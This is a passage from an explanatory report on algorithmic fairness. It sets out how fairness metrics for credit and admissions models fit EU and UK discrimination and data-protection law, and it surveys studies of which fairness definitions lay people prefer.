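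The two shares are equal exactly when both groups have the same acceptance rate, so a lender with no disparity in either direction satisfies conditional demographic parity. Wachter and colleagues change the purpose of the calculation. They want lenders and employers to report the size of the disparity as evidence, and a judge to decide which values of R are reasonable, how large a gap is too large and whether the firm has a justification. In the Berkeley figures, for example, women made up 46% of refusals and 32% of acceptances overall, but 40% of refusals and 42% of acceptances after adjusting for department.

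They argue against turning the measure into a pass mark. European law has no general threshold, because the acceptable gap depends on the harm and on the history of the group concerned. A programmer who fixed a threshold in software would be making a judge's decision without democratic authority. Tests of statistical significance would not help much, since a company with millions of customers will have statistically significant gaps that are too small to matter. An auditor who searched every combination of characteristics would also find some disparities by chance.

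Conditional demographic disparity can understate the harm to a small minority because it reports each group's share of each outcome. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an employer that refuses to hire men with beards. They cite figures that 37% of British men have facial hair and 0.8% of people in England and Wales are Sikh. If every Sikh man has a beard, Sikhs make up about 2% of the men the employer excludes and none of those it doesn't exclude. The measure detects this disparity, which the majority test does not, but puts it at only two percentage points. Yet the rule excludes all Sikh men and just over a third of other men. The Court's comparison in *Seymour-Smith* uses these rates within each group, which show the harm much more clearly. A court should therefore ask for both sets of figures when a minority is small.

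### Do these metrics fit European law?

Later researchers have accepted the emphasis on context but questioned how much any metric can do. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained models on the COMPAS records, the Adult income data and law school data under a demographic parity constraint, then examined the results with conditional demographic disparity. The constraint performed differently on each dataset, and they conclude that whether a decision is legally fair depends on the case and its justification. All three datasets are American, so the experiment shows how the metrics behave but not what a European court would decide.

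They also point out that people often cannot tell that an algorithm has put them at a disadvantage. For example, someone who never sees a job advertisement does not know that other people saw it. An algorithm may also sort people by characteristics that the law does not protect. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a lender that rejects applicants for using an Android phone. This seems unfair, but British law would allow it because neither spending habits nor poverty is a protected characteristic. A measure of disparity between protected groups would reveal the practice only if it affected one group more than another.

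Sargeant and Magnusson mainly object that a gap in outcomes carries little legal weight until someone has asked whether it reflects a real difference. British law, for example, lets financial firms use age to price risk. If older customers are a lower risk than younger ones with the same income, forcing equal predictions would make the older customers pay more than their risk justifies. This is a good argument against imposing conditional parity automatically, but a weaker objection to Wachter and colleagues, who want to use the figures to start an inquiry. Estimation parity is also harder to use as evidence, because it depends on applicants' true risk, which nobody observes, whereas a claimant can count refusals.

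### Protecting sensitive data and measuring discrimination

Even counting refusals by group requires data about the people refused. In *Kelly* (2011) and *Meister* (2012), claimants wanted information about other people to support their discrimination claims, but the EU Court held that the EU's equality directives did not entitle them to it. Wachter and colleagues say data protection weighed against disclosure in both cases. However, if a firm refuses to provide relevant information, a court may shift the burden of proof to the firm, which then has to show it did not discriminate.

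The firm may lack the data too. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. This is partly because the Second World War showed what governments could do with such records. Sex and age are not special categories, so Svea Ekonomi could have compared its acceptance rates for men and women. The lack of data is a greater problem for ethnic and religious minorities, whom the majority test also protects least. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes an exception for data that an organisation needs for reviewing equality between groups.

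Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act created a narrower exception. It allowed the *provider* of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it, to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, and had to delete the sensitive data afterwards. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk. But Svea Ekonomi bought its scores from an outside service. Under the Act's original text, such a service could have used the exception, but a lender that only used the scores, which the Act calls a *deployer*, could not.

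On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to widen this exception as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems, according to Digital Policy Alert. The condition of strict necessity remains, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* notes.

The same law postponed most of the duties that would give firms a reason to use the exception. The duties for most high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). Other high-risk duties start in 2028, according to *EU AI Act Update* (Orrick, 2026). Until December 2027, the ban on discrimination still applies and a lender may check its scores for ethnic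 bias, but the Act does not require the provider of the scoring system to examine the training data for bias.

A separate part of the package would change the GDPR, but it is not yet law. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed only on their negotiating position, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

Data protection law can also help people discover discrimination. In 2019 Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to explain the logic of its automated decisions to another applicant, and ruled that it could not use a fixed upper age limit to judge creditworthiness, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). Such an explanation reveals which inputs a lender uses without disclosing anything about other customers. That is enough to discover discrimination in a case like the Finnish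 one, but it would not reveal that an apparently neutral input disadvantages a minority.

### A similarity metric in court

A claimant could also argue from the other two definitions. Fairness through awareness resembles the law on direct discrimination, which also compares people in similar situations. Deciding that two people are comparable is like setting the distance between them to zero, and the financial details the Tribunal listed as relevant are a rough guide to who is comparable.

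The rest of the metric would be less useful. A court has no obvious reason to decide whether two applicants are 0.2 or 0.3 apart, and if the lender supplied the numbers, the claimant could fairly object that the lender had written its own test. Comparing two individuals also can't show that a neutral rule burdens a group. The Tribunal's ruling also required individual assessment, which treating similar people alike doesn't guarantee. Svea Ekonomi could have treated similar people alike by refusing everyone without looking at their finances.

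### A causal model in court

Lawyers already ask a counterfactual question: would the claimant have received the same treatment *but for* the protected characteristic? In the Finnish case, one could answer it by changing the entry for that characteristic and recalculating the score. Sargeant and Magnusson stress that this kind of legal causation is less formal than causation in computer science; a judge does not need equations for how being a man has affected someone's life.

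Indirect discrimination also requires a causal link, but here the rule must cause the disadvantage. The UK Supreme Court has held that claimants need not prove *why* a rule puts their group at a disadvantage, so they can win without the part of a causal model that is hardest to defend. If a claimant did rely on a full model, the lender's expert could answer with another model that fitted the same data.

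A lender may have more use for a causal diagram, because it has to justify its rule once the claimant has shown a disadvantage. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that a legitimate input should have a plausible causal connection with the outcome. A postcode can help to predict flood damage because the risk of flooding depends on the land. Hair length may be correlated with repayment because both are correlated with sex, but there is no good account of how it would affect repayment. A diagram would make the lender's causal claim explicit, so the claimant could challenge each arrow. The argument would be about one input, which a judge can assess more easily than a claim that an entire model of society is correct.

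Using a causal model to *correct* a score is riskier, as it is under American law. Suppose Svea Ekonomi had added points to every woman's score because its model showed that discrimination had reduced women's incomes. A man who missed the cut-off by a few points could say, as the Finnish applicant did, that he would have got the credit as a woman. In Britain, a good motive would be no defence to a claim of direct discrimination, so a lender there could satisfy counterfactual fairness this way and still break the law.

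## Who should choose the definition, and how: evidence from a credit-rating study

American and European law rule out some ways of making a lender's score fair but leave several definitions open. Developers usually choose among them. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) instead gave that choice to people who might one day apply for the loan.

### What 26 people chose

The researchers recruited 30 people with no training in AI and met each one individually for nearly two hours. They used 1,000 German credit records with 20 features, ranging from age and savings to whether the applicant had registered a telephone. A simple model trained on these records rated applicants as good or bad credit risks. It correctly rated 76% of the 200 applicants whom participants could examine.

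Each participant first picked and ranked the features on which the model should not discriminate. They then matched each feature with one of eight published definitions or a rule of their own, and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. At the end they could change their ranking. Luo and colleagues analysed 26 people's answers, which gave 128 pairs of a feature and a definition:

| Definition | Times chosen |
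|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| The participant's own rule | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional demographic parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 10 |
| Other rules about errors | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who really had good credit. Consistency is a version of fairness through awareness that compares each applicant's rating with those of the five most similar applicants. Most of the participants' own rules combined two of the published ones.

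Experts who work with these records often protect only age, gender and foreign-worker status, and they often apply one definition to everything, with demographic parity among their favourites. The study's 26 participants protected six features on average, and 20 of them used different definitions for different features. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular choices, with 21 people each, but 15 people also protected the telephone feature. One called its use "nonsense" because it does little to predict whether someone will repay. Nobody protected the size of the loan, which they thought was reasonable for a lender to consider.

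They were also strict. Those who chose counterfactual fairness for age would tolerate an average deviation of 6%, so changing an applicant's age could reverse at most 12 of the 200 ratings. A common standard among developers allows a 10% difference between groups.

The study had only 26 participants, and all but one had a university degree. They also had nothing at stake, because nobody told them how the model would rate them.

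### What they meant by counterfactual fairness

To test the most popular definition in this study, the software changed one entry in an applicant's file, left the rest unchanged, and checked whether the rating changed. This is the same kind of test as changing the name on a CV, and it differs from the definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed. A model that never uses the telephone entry passes automatically, no matter how much the rest of the file reveals about who has a telephone.

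Eight participants said they chose the test to remove the influence of irrelevant features. Three of the 26 also said that the model should not have certain features as inputs, but Luo and colleagues left those answers out of the analysis because they concerned inputs rather than results. For a similar reason, they entirely excluded another four people, who cared only about whether the model used good evidence of an applicant's ability to pay. The study is therefore better evidence that people dislike irrelevant inputs than that they would accept a causal model of how gender has shaped someone's income.

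For conditional demographic parity, participants could choose among four explanatory variables: job, savings, employment and credit history. With employment, the software showed them these figures for men and women, to which the last row adds the totals:

| Time in present job | Men rated good | Women rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Over 4 years | 74 of 81 (91%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| 1 to 4 years | 33 of 41 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
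| Under 1 year, or unemployed | 17 of 23 (74%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Everyone | 124 of 145 (86%) | 46 of 55 (84%) |

Women do about as well as men or better in each row, but slightly worse overall, because only 27% of the women had been in their job for over four years, compared with 56% of the men. Whether this difference justifies the overall gap depends, as at Berkeley, on why the women had spent less time in their jobs.

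The third row also shows a practical problem with strict limits. On average, the people who chose conditional parity for applicants' dependents would tolerate a gap of only 3.5 points. The six-point gap is unfair by that standard, but one more man with a good rating would reduce it to less than two points, so a limit this strict needs much larger groups.

### When people have to agree

An institution can't give each applicant their own definition of fairness. In an earlier study, *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024), 18 people chose definitions for a credit-rating model and then negotiated in three teams. Seven ranked conditional demographic parity first, six counterfactual fairness and five consistency. These counts include two people who could not choose between counterfactual fairness and consistency. Again, nobody ranked demographic parity first.

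The participants' arguments resembled those of the researchers. Supporters of conditional parity thought it fairer to compare people with similar jobs or savings. One participant objected that age affects credit history and employment, so comparing people with the same history would hide part of the problem. Five participants worried that nobody could measure similarity objectively.

One team voted, split evenly between conditional parity and counterfactual fairness, and then agreed to use conditional parity for groups and counterfactual fairness when an individual complained. Another insisted on unanimity, reached a deadlock, and settled on a similar combination that also included consistency. The third held a debate, which two members dominated, and ranked counterfactual fairness first.

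These compromises were possible partly because the software used the weaker, one-entry test. In the pool of 2,000 applicants, a rule that ignored group membership and accepted everyone with a certificate would pass both that test and conditional parity. If the software had required full counterfactual fairness instead, the only sensible rule that could meet both criteria would be a lottery giving every applicant the same chance.

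### Other studies, other favourites

None of these people preferred demographic parity, but it best matched most participants' judgments in an experiment by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), reported in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*. Participants saw pairs of algorithms that were equally accurate about ten imaginary people, and chose which was more discriminatory. The researchers used each participant's answers to at most 20 such questions to work out which of four definitions of fairness fit best. Demographic parity was the best fit for 80 of 100 participants when the algorithms predicted crime and 73 of 100 when they predicted skin cancer.

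The other three definitions all concerned errors, so participants could not have favoured conditional parity, fairness through awareness or counterfactual fairness. They also saw only each person's race, sex, prediction and true outcome. Without jobs or savings to compare, they could most easily notice an unequal share of bad predictions. In a smaller trial, Srivastava and colleagues displayed the figures for every definition, and demographic parity matched the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario.

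In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 200 Americans how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. Respondents mostly preferred a division in proportion to those rates, which would be about $31,800 and $18,200 for rates of 70% and 40%. When the rates were 55% and 50%, they rated an equal split as fairer than giving everything to the better payer, so they seem to have regarded applicants as alike only when their rates were fairly close.

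A second experiment with 1,800 people added the applicants' race. When the applicants' repayment rates were 70% and 40%, participants rated an equal split fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate only if that applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues read this as support for affirmative action.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants of every political leaning and group liked algorithms that treated everyone alike and condemned those that favoured privileged groups. Participants disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives thought them as bad as discrimination. In bail decisions, racial minorities and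 the majority disagreed. Telling people beforehand that the system was unjust made no difference. Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised.

In these studies, people's preferences depend heavily on which definitions they can choose from and what they know about the applicants, so the results don't show a single public idea of fairness. People most consistently prefer equal treatment of those who seem equally deserving, the point on which the formal definitions disagree.

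### Who should decide?

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the similarity metric, or a civil rights organisation to propose one. A public rule applies to every lender and prevents each from picking a definition it already passes. Dwork and colleagues add that a guarantee of fairness would free a firm from regulatory worries, so it could invest in better predictions. But regulators change their positions when governments do, as American agencies did over disparate impact in 2026. Regulators can also use unfair algorithms themselves. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to help settle grades for university entrance. Makhlouf and colleagues report that nearly 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that the algorithm hurt students from disadvantaged communities while inflating private schools' results.

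Judges can look at one practice in detail, hear both sides and ask whether a particular gap has a good reason. Wachter and colleagues think this judgment cannot be automated in Europe, because the law has no fixed test, by design. But a court acts only after someone has suffered and sued. The Finnish applicant waited more than two and a half years for his ruling, and a lender building a model needs an answer sooner.

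Kamiran and Žliobaitė would let experts in the field choose the explanatory variable if the law does not. An admissions officer knows which courses need mathematics, and a credit analyst knows which debts predict default. Dwork and colleagues mention a system for cardiologists that finds similar earlier patients and collects other doctors' opinions of them. Defining "similar" there requires medical knowledge. But knowing what predicts an outcome does not settle which differences between groups are acceptable, and the expert often works for the institution whose decisions are in question.

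The people affected have to live with the decision, and they notice things that experts overlook, such as the telephone. But they disagree, often according to who would benefit. The first team in the negotiation study agreed to drop minority preferences, which is a questionable way to choose a protection for minorities. A panel of applicants would also leave out people who never apply because they expect to be refused.

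It seems best to divide the work. Applicants and others affected are well placed to say which reasons they would accept for a refusal, and experts can say whether those reasons predict anything. A regulator can then publish the rule, and courts can hear complaints from anyone it treats badly, including members of a group that was outvoted.

### Six questions in order

An institution choosing a definition can work through six questions, starting with the two whose answers can rule out a method even if people like it.

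1. **What does the law forbid at the moment of decision?** A ban on using group membership rules out any correction by group, though the institution may still be able to compare groups afterwards.
2. **May anyone collect or estimate group membership?** If not, nobody can compare group rates. The institution can still use a metric that ignores the protected attribute.
3. **Are past outcomes trustworthy?** If prejudice has affected them, equal error rates prove little. Both forms of demographic parity can do without outcomes.
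4. **Is there an explanatory variable that those affected would accept?** If so, conditional demographic parity is a natural test. If not, the overall gap between groups needs some other justification.
5. **Can anyone defend a causal model?** If so, and if the law permits the correction, counterfactual fairness becomes possible. Where the law forbids it, the model can still help to choose inputs that group membership has not influenced.
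6. **Who can contest the result?** A definition gives little protection if only the institution can check it.

The answer to the second question should not depend on law alone, since people may object to handing over sensitive data. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) offers some evidence that they would accept a risk, from a survey in which people could choose less bias in exchange for a greater chance that an attacker could find out whose records a system had used. In a prison scenario, 48 of 99 participants chose no bias and a high risk, about twice as many as would be expected if they had picked among the four options at random. Choosing this in a survey is not the same as agreeing to state one's race on a loan application. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) considers a safer arrangement for hiring, in which people donate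 protected data and multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another the records.

### A car lender and a university

An American car lender and an American university, both worried about race, would answer the six questions like this:

| Question | Car lender | University |
|---|---|---|
| May it use race to decide? | No | No, but it may consider an applicant's own account of how race affected their life |
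| Can anyone know applicants' race? | An auditor can estimate it | Usually, from the university's records |
| Are past outcomes trustworthy? | Repayment is a fact, but is known only for borrowers | Grades are judgments, and are known only for students who got in |
| Is there an acceptable explanatory variable? | For dealer markup, the risk-based rate | Department, for the committee's decisions only |
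| Can anyone defend a causal model? | Hardly, because race may have influenced most of the credit file | Perhaps for one step, such as a mathematics requirement |
| Who can contest the result? | Someone who can compare many contracts | Staff, students and applicants, if the university publishes its figures |

For dealer markup, the lender's answers support fairness through awareness, which here means charging the same markup to all borrowers who get the same risk-based rate. An outside auditor can check this by comparing markups across estimated racial groups at each rate.

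Loan approvals are a harder case because the lender's own model produces the risk rating, so the lender can't take the rating as given and would have to defend the model's inputs. The credit-rating studies suggest that applicants would accept savings and employment more readily than a telephone number, though some would object that savings and employment also reflect past disadvantage.

The university should start with conditional demographic parity, comparing applicants to the same department. It also needs to publish how many people from each group applied to each department, because equal admission rates can hide discouragement like that recorded by the Academic Senate at Berkeley. A causal diagram could help answer narrower questions, such as whether a mathematics requirement keeps people out of a course that hardly uses mathematics. If it does, the university can drop the requirement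 for everyone.

Fairness through awareness is less useful to the university, since an admissions committee may have no common measure for charity work and science prizes.

A correction also affects other people differently at the two institutions. A lender can approve everyone who qualifies, so a flat markup takes nothing from other applicants. A university with limited places must reject one person to admit another, so the people who would lose places are also affected and should have a say in choosing the explanatory variable.

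Neither institution adopts counterfactual fairness as its decision rule, mainly because of the first question. Even where the law allowed corrections by group, the university would have to persuade a rejected applicant that its equations were right.

### Other guides to the choice

Makhlouf and colleagues' survey ends with a decision diagram for choosing a definition. Its criteria include whether a true outcome exists, whether groups differ in how often it occurs, which errors are most harmful, and whether a regulation applies. Two of these overlap with the six questions, which leave out the harm from errors because none of the three definitions measures errors. A court deciding whom to detain would do better to start with that harm. However, the survey covers only cases where the decision does not affect the outcome. This is a serious limit in lending, where a refusal can itself make someone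 more likely to default later.

Carey and Wu explain the philosophical and legal ideas behind each definition because they think the choice would otherwise remain purely technical. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 measures according to the data each can handle. Most are defined for one protected attribute at a time, often with only two values, so a lender worried about both race and sex would have to adapt them. Bian and You also reject the view, which they have heard from reviewers, that social considerations are not a computer scientist's job.

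Any list of questions can give a false sense of certainty. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) argues that both fairness metrics and court rulings often leave their moral assumptions unstated. The first of the six questions may need a lawyer's judgment about a particular case, and a later answer can require revisiting an earlier one. Ten of the 26 participants in the credit-rating study changed their priorities after working with the definitions, so an institution that consults applicants should ask them again after they have seen the effects of their first choice.
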